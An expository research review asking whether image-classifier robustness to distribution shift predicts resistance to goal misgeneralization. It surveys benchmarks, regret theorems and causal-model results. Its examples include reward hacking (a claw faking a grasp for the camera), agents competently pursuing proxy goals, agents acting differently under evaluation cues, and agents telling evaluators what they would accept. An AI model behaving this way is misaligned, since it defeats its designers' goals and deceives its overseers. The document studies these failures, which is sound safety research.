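# Does robustness to natural distribution shift predict resistance to goal misgeneralization?

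## Two kinds of generalization failure and how each is measured

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct. Robustness to distribution shift is the ability to keep performing well on data that differ from the training data. Researchers have mostly studied the two on different systems. Much of the work on robustness uses image classifiers and reports a single number, accuracy. Work on goal misgeneralization has relied heavily on agents in games and mazes, whose movements an experimenter can watch.

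### Training and testing

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised learning, developers supply examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the agent collects more reward, a numerical score for what it does. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy.

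The usual test of a trained network, called an in-distribution (ID) test, uses new examples from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different source, and the difference between the two sources is called distribution shift.

In-distribution (ID) tests don't establish how a network will behave on other data, because many different networks can fit the same training data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes two parameter settings that both score well in training but behave differently on test data from a different distribution. Which one a developer gets depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values, and partly on inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others.

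### Three kinds of shift

Synthetic corruption is the easiest shift to produce. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effect and digital distortion, each at five levels of severity, to test photographs from ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset. The object in each picture stays the same, so the correct answer does too. Researchers still use the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly lowers the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from the third severity level upward.

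A natural distribution shift arises in ordinary data collection, without anyone editing the examples. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembles ten datasets with such shifts. In one, Camelyon17, a classifier learns to detect tumors in tissue images from several hospitals and is then tested on images from a new hospital. Accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the new one.

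Part of that gap may arise because images from the new hospital are harder to classify. Koh and colleagues give the example of a wheat detector, which will miss more wheat heads in the test region if the plants grow more densely there, wherever it was trained. Where the data allow it, they account for this by training a second model on a mixture of both sources and comparing the two models on the same test set. They also chose datasets in which the drop was large and left out real shifts that did little harm, so WILDS can't be used to estimate how often a change of hospital or camera matters.

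The third kind of shift breaks or reverses a shortcut feature, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer in training but not necessarily elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network trained on photographs in which most cows stand on grass. The network can score well by detecting grass, but if it learns to do so, it will misclassify a cow on a beach.

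*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a test in which the correlation between color and label reverses after training. The task is to tell handwritten digits from 0 to 4 apart from digits from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so a classifier using only the digit's shape could reach 75% accuracy at best. The digits were then colored red or green so that color matched the label in 80% of cases in one training set and 90% in another, but in only 10% of cases at test. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test, where guessing would have given 50%. A network given the same digits in gray scored 73.0%, so the shapes contained enough information to do much better. The score far below chance means that the network still detected color accurately, but color now predicted the wrong label.

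Language models also learn shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a language model the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The model answered "France", apparently because the words follow the grammatical pattern of "Where is Paris located?"

These categories overlap because "natural" and "synthetic" describe how a shift came about, while breaking a shortcut is an effect a shift has on a particular model. A photograph of a cow on a beach is natural, yet it breaks the usual link between an animal and its background. The Waterbirds benchmark, which *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses, breaks the same sort of link artificially by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land or water. A natural shift may therefore break the shortcut a model relies on or leave it intact.

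### Effective robustness

Raw OOD accuracy is an awkward measure of robustness because a model's high OOD accuracy may reflect only its high ID accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that, across many models and many shifts, OOD accuracy rises nearly linearly with ID accuracy when both are suitably transformed. The pattern held across network designs, training-set sizes and lengths of training.

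Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed a way to separate the two. They fit a line through ordinary models, those without any special robustness training, and use it to work out β(x), the OOD accuracy to expect from a model whose ID accuracy is x. The effective robustness ρ of a model f is then

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

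A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. Taori and colleagues give the example of model A, which scores 80% ID and 75% OOD, and model B, which scores 90% ID and 76% OOD. B's OOD accuracy is one point higher. But if the line predicts 71% OOD for a model at 80% ID and 85% for a model at 90% ID, A has an effective robustness of +4 points and B has −9 points, so A ranks higher on effective robustness.

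A change in training can lift a model above the line while lowering both of its accuracies, so positive effective robustness does not make a model useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy compared with the same model without the intervention. They tested image classifiers trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations designed to cause errors. On similar frames from the same video, these classifiers averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but relative robustness for one common network design averaged −8.5 points.

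The measure also depends on a reliable baseline. If the points do not lie near a line, there is no clear "expected" accuracy to subtract. Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation on some synthetic corruptions and on Camelyon17, the hospital dataset.

### Skills and goals

An accuracy score counts every error alike, but for an agent it matters whether it fails because it has lost its skill or because it is using that skill for something else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated benign failures, in which a system does not act capably in a novel situation, from malign ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) placed the distinction on two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", and concluded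 that more robustness is not always good, because people might prefer some systems to be totally confused in new situations than to competently pursue the wrong goal.

The intended goal is the one the designers want an agent to pursue, and a proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behavior in training. Capability misgeneralization occurs when an agent loses competence in a new situation, and goal misgeneralization occurs when it competently pursues a proxy goal instead. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). Agents were trained on video-game levels that always had a coin at the far end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents still ran skillfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

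Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that shows several of the possible outcomes in one setting. An agent must visit colored spheres in an order it is not given at the start. During training, an expert partner visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. The agent also observes its own rewards, so it could detect a mistake.

| | The intended goal carries over | The intended goal does not carry over |
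|---|---|---|
| **Skill carries over** | Intended generalization: paired with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent notices the negative reward, stops following and explores. | Goal misgeneralization: the agent moves deftly past obstacles and keeps following the wrong partner. |
| **Skill does not carry over** | Capability misgeneralization: the agent heads for the right spheres but rarely reaches them. | Both fail: the agent heads for the wrong spheres and rarely reaches those either. |

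The agent in the experiment did what the upper right cell describes, and collected more and more negative reward. When the experimenters instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This failure belongs in the bottom row, but we can't tell which cell because incoherent behavior gives no evidence about the agent's goal. Shah and colleagues classify it as capability misgeneralization, as most people would. The agent did less harm when stuck, since standing still or moving at random usually earned a reward of 0 or 1.

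Improving a system's skill can make the failure in the top right cell worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that estimates how good each outcome is. Better predictions would probably reduce capability misgeneralization, but they also make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcomes if its estimates of what is good are systematically off.

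Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new environment together with behavior better explained as pursuing some reward than as following a fixed rule that optimizes nothing. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they provisionally take to mean that a little extra tuning would make it perform the task well. Neither definition depends on the network containing anything like a desire. In practice, experimenters put the agent in distinguishing situations, where the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behavior, and count how often it competently follows the proxy. They therefore have to guess the proxy in advance, which isn't necessary for measuring accuracy at a new hospital.

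Colored MNIST looks much like goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues note. But skill and goal are hard to separate in a classifier, whereas an agent can still know how its environment works while pursuing the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this as the difference between shortcut policies and shortcut reward functions. Evidence about shortcuts in classifiers is therefore relevant to goals only by analogy.

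### Goal misgeneralization is not a flawed reward

Systems also misbehave because their designers rewarded the wrong thing. Ngo and colleagues describe human supervisors training a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the supervisors rewarded it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this kind of problem as goal misspecification, separately from goal misgeneralization. It is also called specification gaming or reward hacking.

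We can tell them apart by how the misbehavior scores on the training reward. The claw's trick scored well, while the agent that followed the wrong partner scored terribly on the same reward that had trained it, because its training had contained too little to rule out "follow your partner" as a goal. This test requires knowing how the training signal would have scored the behavior, and sometimes nobody does. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this as only a possible case of goal misgeneralization, because the people rating answers had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness and may well have preferred such an answer.

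### What "predict" could mean

The claim that robustness to natural shift predicts resistance to goal misgeneralization has at least three readings, and one can be true while another is false.

The claim may be that, across a population of models, those that hold up better under natural shift are also more likely to keep the intended goal. Comparisons across many models provide direct evidence on this if both properties have been measured on the same models. Even then, a correlation could come from a common cause such as size or general ability. Effective robustness was invented to deal with this problem when comparing accuracy.

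The claim may instead be that a training change which raises robustness also makes the model more likely to learn the intended goal. One candidate is domain randomization, which means training on situations sampled at random from a wide, fixed distribution. Only controlled experiments that change the training and measure both results can settle this. Such experiments can also test harmful changes. Fine-tuning a language model on narrow data sometimes produces broad misbehavior, known as emergent misalignment, and an experimenter can check whether robustness scores also change.

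For someone deciding whether to deploy a system, the most important question is whether a good benchmark score is grounds for believing that this particular system has the intended goal. A correlation across past models helps answer this only if the new system resembles them. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often systems with the intended goal pass the test than systems with a proxy goal do, which in turn depends on the situations the test contains. Theory can address that comparison in general, and observing agents in use can reveal systems that passed and then pursued the wrong goal. Studies of network internals provide less direct evidence by showing whether the features behind a robust score also help determine what the system pursues.

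Training history is another possible predictor. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use the sequence of goals a maze-running agent was trained on, without any robustness score, to try to forecast which objects it will pursue in unfamiliar mazes.

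## What theory says a robustness test can reveal about a goal

A robustness test can reveal an agent's goal only if it includes distinguishing situations, where the intended and proxy goals diverge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for a high average score can leave an agent with the wrong goal if distinguishing situations are rare, while training against the worst case cannot. Their reasoning also applies to benchmarks, because a benchmark score is an average over situations.

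### Levels, regret and shifts

The formalism treats an environment as a set of levels. A level fixes whatever can vary between attempts, such as the walls of a maze and the agent's starting position. The agent's policy π may depend on the level θ. Its expected return V(π; θ), on a scale from 0 to 1, is the average total reward it collects in that level, with later rewards counting for less.

Expected regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets:

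G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

Regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's return, distinguishes a bad choice from a hard level. Suppose a mouse in a maze earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese. If walls block every path to the cheese, every policy has zero return and zero regret. If the mouse could reach the cheese but runs elsewhere, its regret is high.

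Suppose the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Mazes with the cheese in that corner are non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return on the intended goal. For instance, if the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can achieve the proxy goal by running to the corner and staying there until time runs out.

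When the distribution shifts from training to deployment, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α to β, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one. These shares don't measure how different the new levels look. For example, a shift could rearrange every wall in the maze but leave the cheese in the corner in every level.

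### Why a high average return leaves the goal open

Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximize average return over the training levels. Real training never exactly reaches the maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider every policy whose average return is within a small distance ε of it. They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return on the intended goal.

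The proof constructs such a policy. It does what is best for the proxy goal in every level, and in C-distinguishing levels it does so in a way that loses more than C. In training, the policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so its average loss is at most α and therefore at most ε. In deployment they make up a share β, and the policy loses more than C in each, so its average loss is above βC.

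For example, suppose training gets within 0.02 of the best return, 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and C is 0.5. The proxy-seeking policy loses at most 0.01 in training, too little for training to rule it out. In deployment it loses more than 0.45.

This policy loses more than αC in training, so requiring nearly optimal training performance rules it out once αC reaches ε. If 10% of training levels distinguished the wrong goal from the intended one, its loss would be above 0.05. A small share of distinguishing levels can therefore be enough if the policy loses a lot on each one, but the share must be much larger if it loses little.

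The theorem proves that a bad policy exists among the nearly optimal ones, but not that training will find it. That depends on inductive biases, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of their model. In their maze experiments, training sometimes does find such a policy. Brown and Young study the question empirically, using agents from over 100 training pipelines.

### Training against the worst case

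The alternative is to minimize the maximum expected regret. For each policy, a hypothetical adversary chooses the mixture of levels in which that policy has the most expected regret, and the best policy is the one for which this maximum is lowest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of this optimum also comes within ε of the best return on the intended goal in deployment.

The adversary could have chosen the deployment levels, so regret in deployment can't exceed worst-case regret. The policy may depend on the level, so a single policy can be optimal on every level, which makes the lowest possible worst-case regret zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level. A mouse that ignored cheese would fail this standard, because the adversary would move the cheese out of the corner.

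The guarantee concerns what the agent achieves. It rules out the previous theorem's poorly performing proxy-seeking policy whenever ε is no larger than βC, but an agent can still pursue a proxy if doing so lowers its performance by less than ε. That reduction matters little to a designer who cares about behavior.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return under every possible mixture of levels is within ε of the minimax-regret optimum. So a policy is robust to every shift within the set of levels exactly when its worst-case regret is near-optimal.

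All of this depends on the reward being correct in the distinguishing levels. If it is wrong there, the adversary will select those levels and train the agent heavily on the wrong reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in such corner cases, since designers tend not to consider them.

For the method to work, developers must also be able to train in distinguishing levels before deployment, for instance in a simulator, although they need not know in advance what the proxy is or which levels would expose it. The guarantee covers only deployment levels in the set the adversary chooses from.

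Relaxing either of two further assumptions weakens the guarantee. If the adversary finds only a mixture within δ of the worst one, the guarantee loosens from ε to ε + δ. If the agent can't tell which level it is in, some regret may be unavoidable. For example, if an agent faces two identical doors, and the reward is behind the left door in one level and the right door in another, no policy can be optimal in both. The guarantee then loosens by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst case and in deployment, because an agent trained on the worst case has no incentive to do better than that case allows.

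### What a benchmark ranking reveals

Suppose two agents take the same benchmark. One pursues the proxy goal, succeeding in 95% of non-distinguishing situations and in none of the distinguishing ones. The other pursues the intended goal and succeeds in 90% of situations of either kind. If a share d of the benchmark is distinguishing, the proxy-seeking agent scores 0.95(1 − d) and the other scores 0.90. The agent with the intended goal ranks higher only if

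0.95(1 − d) < 0.90, which means d > 1 − 0.90/0.95 ≈ 5.3%.

| Distinguishing share of the benchmark | Score of the proxy-seeking agent | Score of the agent with the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| 5.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 90.0% |

A developer who chose the higher scorer on a benchmark with 1% distinguishing situations would choose the wrong agent. The threshold rises with the gap in skill. If the agent with the intended goal succeeded only 75% of the time, more than 21% of the situations would need to be distinguishing for it to score higher. Luck also raises the threshold, because an agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. If the proxy-seeking agent got 30% of distinguishing situations right by chance, the threshold in the original example would rise from 5.3% to 7.7%.

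Averaging causes much of this trouble. A score of 85.5% could come from a proxy-seeking agent on a benchmark where 10% of situations are distinguishing, or from a slightly clumsy agent with the intended goal. Scoring the distinguishing situations separately would quickly show which agent it was. An agent that succeeds in 90% of them would fail ten independent ones in a row about once in ten billion tries, whereas the proxy-seeking agent in the example would always fail all ten.

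So an agent that is robust to every shift in the set must have the right goal, at least as far as behavior is concerned. If the shifts tested include no distinguishing situations, two equally skilled agents with different goals are equally likely to pass, so passing is no evidence of which goal an agent has. Most real benchmarks lie somewhere in between, and usually nobody has measured d. Whether image benchmarks expose reliance on the wrong feature at all is an empirical question.

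Robustness could still correlate with learning the intended goal, even though it doesn't logically imply it. Whatever makes some networks more robust might also make them more likely to learn that goal, and then a high score would be evidence that a network had learned it, even on a test with d = 0. The theorems don't rule this out or make it likely.

Adding more tests doesn't necessarily help either. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers agents whose behavior depends on cues that tend to accompany evaluation, and concludes that a finite set of behavioral tests may not single out one hypothesis about what the agent is aligned to. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the hypotheses under consideration include some that agree on every tested interaction but diverge elsewhere. Someone who expects training to favor simple, consistent goals could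 accept the result and still doubt that such hypotheses describe real systems.

### Whether robustness can make matters worse

Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it in the new situation. Without enough diversity, reinforcement learning agents tend to memorize action sequences that work in the training levels. When the level changes, such an agent fails at the task without pursuing a wrong goal.

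Goal misgeneralization thus requires robust skill, almost by definition, since it means competently pursuing a proxy. Some training changes that raise robustness will make an agent that would have gotten stuck run competently to the wrong place instead, and a comparison that included many incompetent agents could show robustness and goal misgeneralization rising together. But this requirement gives no reason to think that a skilled agent is more likely than a clumsy one to have learned the wrong goal.

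Langosco and colleagues say their conditions are not sufficient. They also consider them weak, because almost every real problem requires diverse training and because complex environments contain many proxies. Whether an agent learns a proxy also depends on its inductive biases. They expect it to learn the proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it relies on simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback. They draw an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, although humans care more about food and love.

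"Diverse" can also mean different things. In a video game, varying the platforms and enemies builds the skill of getting through levels, while varying the coin's position breaks the correlation between the coin and the end of the level. A training set or benchmark can have plenty of the first kind of variety and none of the second.

More skill can also lead to worse outcomes when an agent has the wrong goal. In the planning agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, better predictions don't correct biased estimates of which outcomes are good, so they make the agent better at reaching the wrong ones.

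How much harm this does depends on how often the goals come apart and how bad the proxy's results are. Suppose an agent with the proxy goal and skill k earns k on average in ordinary situations and −hk in distinguishing ones, where h measures the harm. If a share β of deployment is distinguishing, its average result is

k(1 − β − hβ).

More skill improves this result if β is below 1/(1 + h) and worsens it if β is above. When a success at the wrong goal does as much harm as an ordinary success does good, h is 1 and the break-even point is 50%. When it does nine times as much harm, the break-even point is 10%. In the benchmark example, the wrong goal earned nothing, so h was zero and more skill never worsened the result. Ngo and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for systems that can do serious damage, where the harm from even infrequent disagreement between the goals can outweigh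 the gain in ordinary performance.

The argument also takes the biased estimates as given, but in a real network they might depend on the agent's predictions. An agent with a richer understanding of its environment could learn the intended goal more easily, because an agent must represent a coin before it can pursue one. Whether that happens, too, depends on training rather than planning.

### Competent everywhere, with the wrong goal

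Langosco and colleagues' conditions leave open how robust an agent could be while having the wrong goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that there need be no limit to its robustness. The paper is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts their developers can't check, but the lemma it uses is more general.

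An agent is robustly capable for a goal on a set of distributions if it chooses an optimal policy for that goal on each of them. A training environment is ambiguous between the training goal U and another goal U′ if the two goals have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. U′ diverges substantially from U if there is some shift under which every policy optimal for U′ does very badly on U.

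The lemma concerns a training method that may produce any agent robustly capable for U on the training distributions. Such a method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent U′.

To prove it, Friedl and colleagues take an agent that is optimal for U′ under every possible shift and has an accurate model of its environment. In training, whatever is optimal for U′ is also optimal for U, so the agent gets a perfect score. Under the shift where the goals diverge, it does very badly on U.

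Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a proxy-seeking policy that survived because training was slightly imperfect. Friedl and colleagues' agent is a harsher case because it survives even perfect training, provided that no situation in the training set distinguishes between the goals.

The lemma is consistent with the guarantee for minimax regret, where robustness to every shift implied the right goal, because the two results measure success differently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure it by the intended goal, so a policy that fails under even one shift isn't robust. The agent in the lemma is robustly capable by the standard of its own goal, and this kind of competence is compatible with any goal. People who praise a system for remaining competent in unfamiliar conditions often mean something closer to this second kind of robustness.

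The weak point is the assumption that training could produce any robustly capable agent. Inductive biases could favor U, but a developer relying on this would need evidence about those biases, which the training score can't provide.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn either to identify correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. These goals lead to different judgments on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to spot, and the engineer's scores for that code are wrong. Testing the agent on code from new projects would be a natural shift, but it wouldn't distinguish the goals as long as the engineer judges that code correctly.

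A further theorem from Friedl and colleagues drops the assumption that the reward is correct in distinguishing situations. It covers an evaluator who makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Under some technical conditions, robust capability then guarantees that the agent gives the answers the evaluator would accept instead of the ones it believes. Strictly speaking, this is a flawed reward and not goal misgeneralization, but a developer looking only at high scores would have trouble telling which problem they had.

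### Robust agents and causal models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes the best theoretical case for a link between robustness and goals. It proves that an agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model represents which variables influence which others, so an agent can use it to predict the effects of changing one of them, which it couldn't do from correlations alone.

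One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system would need similar knowledge to adapt as well as the doctor does.

The proof works by inferring an agent's beliefs from the points at which it switches its decision. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a hidden variable Y is 1 or 0 and earns one point if it is right. An experimenter announces a shift in which Y is set to 0 with probability q and otherwise left alone. If Y is normally 1 with probability p, then under the shift it is 1 with probability (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent guesses 1 until this falls below one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.8. The experimenter can work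 out how other variables affect Y by repeating the procedure while changing them.

Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all environments that meet their conditions, this recovers the whole causal structure behind the agent's utility, the quantity that scores its decisions. If the agent isn't quite optimal, the recovered model contains errors, which grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The result holds for any agent architecture and training method.

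This removes one source of bad generalization. A system that relies on a shortcut treats a correlation as more dependable than it is. For example, a classifier that identified digits by their color couldn't keep its regret low under every possible change of color. If failures in new situations always came from mistaken beliefs of this kind, sufficiently broad robustness would prevent them.

But the theorem assumes that the utility is known and doesn't change. Suppose that, in the guessing example, a correct guess of 1 earned two points instead of one. The agent would then keep guessing 1 until its probability fell below one third, and the same switch at q = 0.375 would imply p ≈ 0.53 instead of 0.8. An experimenter who was wrong about the agent's utility would therefore misjudge its beliefs. To tell the two agents apart, the experimenter can set Y to 1 with a known probability of 40%. The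 agent with equal payoffs then guesses 0, and the other guesses 1.

Richens and Everitt also prove, in the other direction, that an accurate causal model is enough to find optimal policies for any utility that depends on the variables in the model, without further data. This further weakens the case for a link, because an agent can use the model to pursue a proxy goal just as effectively as the intended one. The result could help developers, since an agent that already understands its environment might need little retraining once someone notices that its goal is wrong. It also fits Ngo and colleagues' worry about an agent using a better model to pursue a biased goal.

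The theorem doesn't even imply that an agent with the wrong goal understands what it should have been pursuing, because the recovered model covers only variables that influence the agent's utility. If an agent's utility depends only on reaching the end of a level, the coin may not affect that utility, and the agent could be perfectly robust by its own standard without representing coins.

The proof also requires low regret under shifts to every variable in the environment, far more than any benchmark covers, though Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still implies some causal knowledge. It applies only to decisions that don't alter the parts of the environment that the utility depends on, so it covers classification but not moving through a maze. Friedl and colleagues cite later work that partly extends the result to decisions that do alter them.

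In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer about an agent's future choices when both its beliefs and its goal are uncertain. They begin with an agent that is optimal for a known utility and has accurate beliefs about the effects of its actions in training. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how often each works for patients with different blood pressures. Doctors then consider using it on people who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level.

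Two different causal models fit everything the system has seen. Under one, the new drug gives treatment 1 a success rate of 80% and treatment 0 a success rate of 20%. Under the other, the rates are 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. An observer who knows only the system's past behavior can't tell which model it has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

In other cases, Bellot and colleagues show that an observer may be able to rule out some of the agent's choices, especially if the new condition was already common in training. They also show that watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. Robustness tests can therefore help, because each additional environment constrains what the agent might believe. But an observer who knows only that some variable will change in an unspecified way can't rule out any choices.

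They then drop the assumption that the agent values what the observer measures. For each of the two treatments, they calculate the lowest advantage it could have over the other by the agent's own estimate, on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's lowest possible advantage is above zero. When the agent's utility is known, the two figures are −0.4 and −0.8. If the agent pursues a proxy that is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the real measure of health is satisfied, they fall to −0.64 and −0.82. With no assumption about how the proxy relates to the real measure, both fall to −1, and the observer can't predict anything about what the agent will do from its record.

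## Comparisons across many image and text classifiers

Robustness might predict an agent's goal if it were a general trait, with some networks handling every new situation better than others. In that case, a classifier that copes well with one ordinary shift should also cope well with another, which is easier to check. Researchers have trained and tested more than 100,000 classifiers in studies of this kind. Models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data, and this accounts for most of the agreement between robustness tests. Among models that are equally accurate on familiar data, success on one shift is often poor evidence of success on another.

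### From corrupted images to new photographs

Real images of every new condition are expensive to collect, so developers would like to test on artificially corrupted images instead. Taori and colleagues checked whether tests on corrupted images can replace tests on real ones by evaluating 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Developers had tried to make 86 of these classifiers robust, for instance by training on adversarial examples or distorted images. The conditions included seven natural shifts, one of which was ImageNetV2, a test set whose creators repeated the original ImageNet procedure with new photographs.

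Among the models with nonstandard training, effective robustness to corruption had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so a straight line accounted for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05, which is practically zero.

An average over dozens of corruptions could hide one that predicts well. Taori and colleagues found that brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted results on new datasets better than some other corruptions, but none predicted them consistently. Training on brightened or blurred images also gave models no substantial effective robustness on the new datasets. So a corruption that helps predict which existing models are robust may still not improve robustness when used in training.

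Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't help much. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model, trained on 300 times as much data as usual, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Synthetic methods did transfer in some cases. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, combining two methods that distort the training images gave 11.2 points of effective robustness.

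Synthetic tests look better in newer work on semantic segmentation, a different task in which a model labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road or pedestrian. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, report a strong correlation between average performance on synthetic corruptions and on real street scenes with bad weather or poor light. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) breaks this down by corruption type and finds a strong correlation for artificial snow but only weak ones for artificial fog and brightness changes.

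These are correlations between performance scores, whereas Taori and colleagues first subtracted the performance that ordinary accuracy predicts. The two results are compatible because a segmentation model that is better at everything will do better in both real and artificial snow. Synthetic corruptions can help a developer choose the model that will perform best in bad weather, even if they reveal little about robustness beyond general skill.

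### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues found a near-linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy in a study of more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks. They applied a probit transformation to both accuracies, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, going from 84.1% to 97.7% is as large a gain as going from 50% to 84.1%.

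The table shows R², the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
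| Wildlife photographs (models pretrained on ImageNet) | Photographs from new cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs (models trained from scratch) | Photographs from new cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Pretraining on ImageNet moved models up the same line for satellite images but put them on a different line for wildlife camera images. Miller and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet contains photographs from many viewpoints, which would help with new cameras on the ground but not with satellites, which always take pictures from directly overhead.

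They also offer a simple mathematical model of why lines appear. Two classes of data form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, centered at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier assigns a point to a class according to its position along some direction θ, which we can take to have length 1. Its ID accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ. It also pushes their centers a distance β in opposite directions along a random line Δ. The transformed OOD accuracy is then

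Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is close to zero and the last term nearly vanishes. The remaining terms give a straight line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% ID accuracy gets about 91.9% OOD, and one with 84.1% gets about 75.8%.

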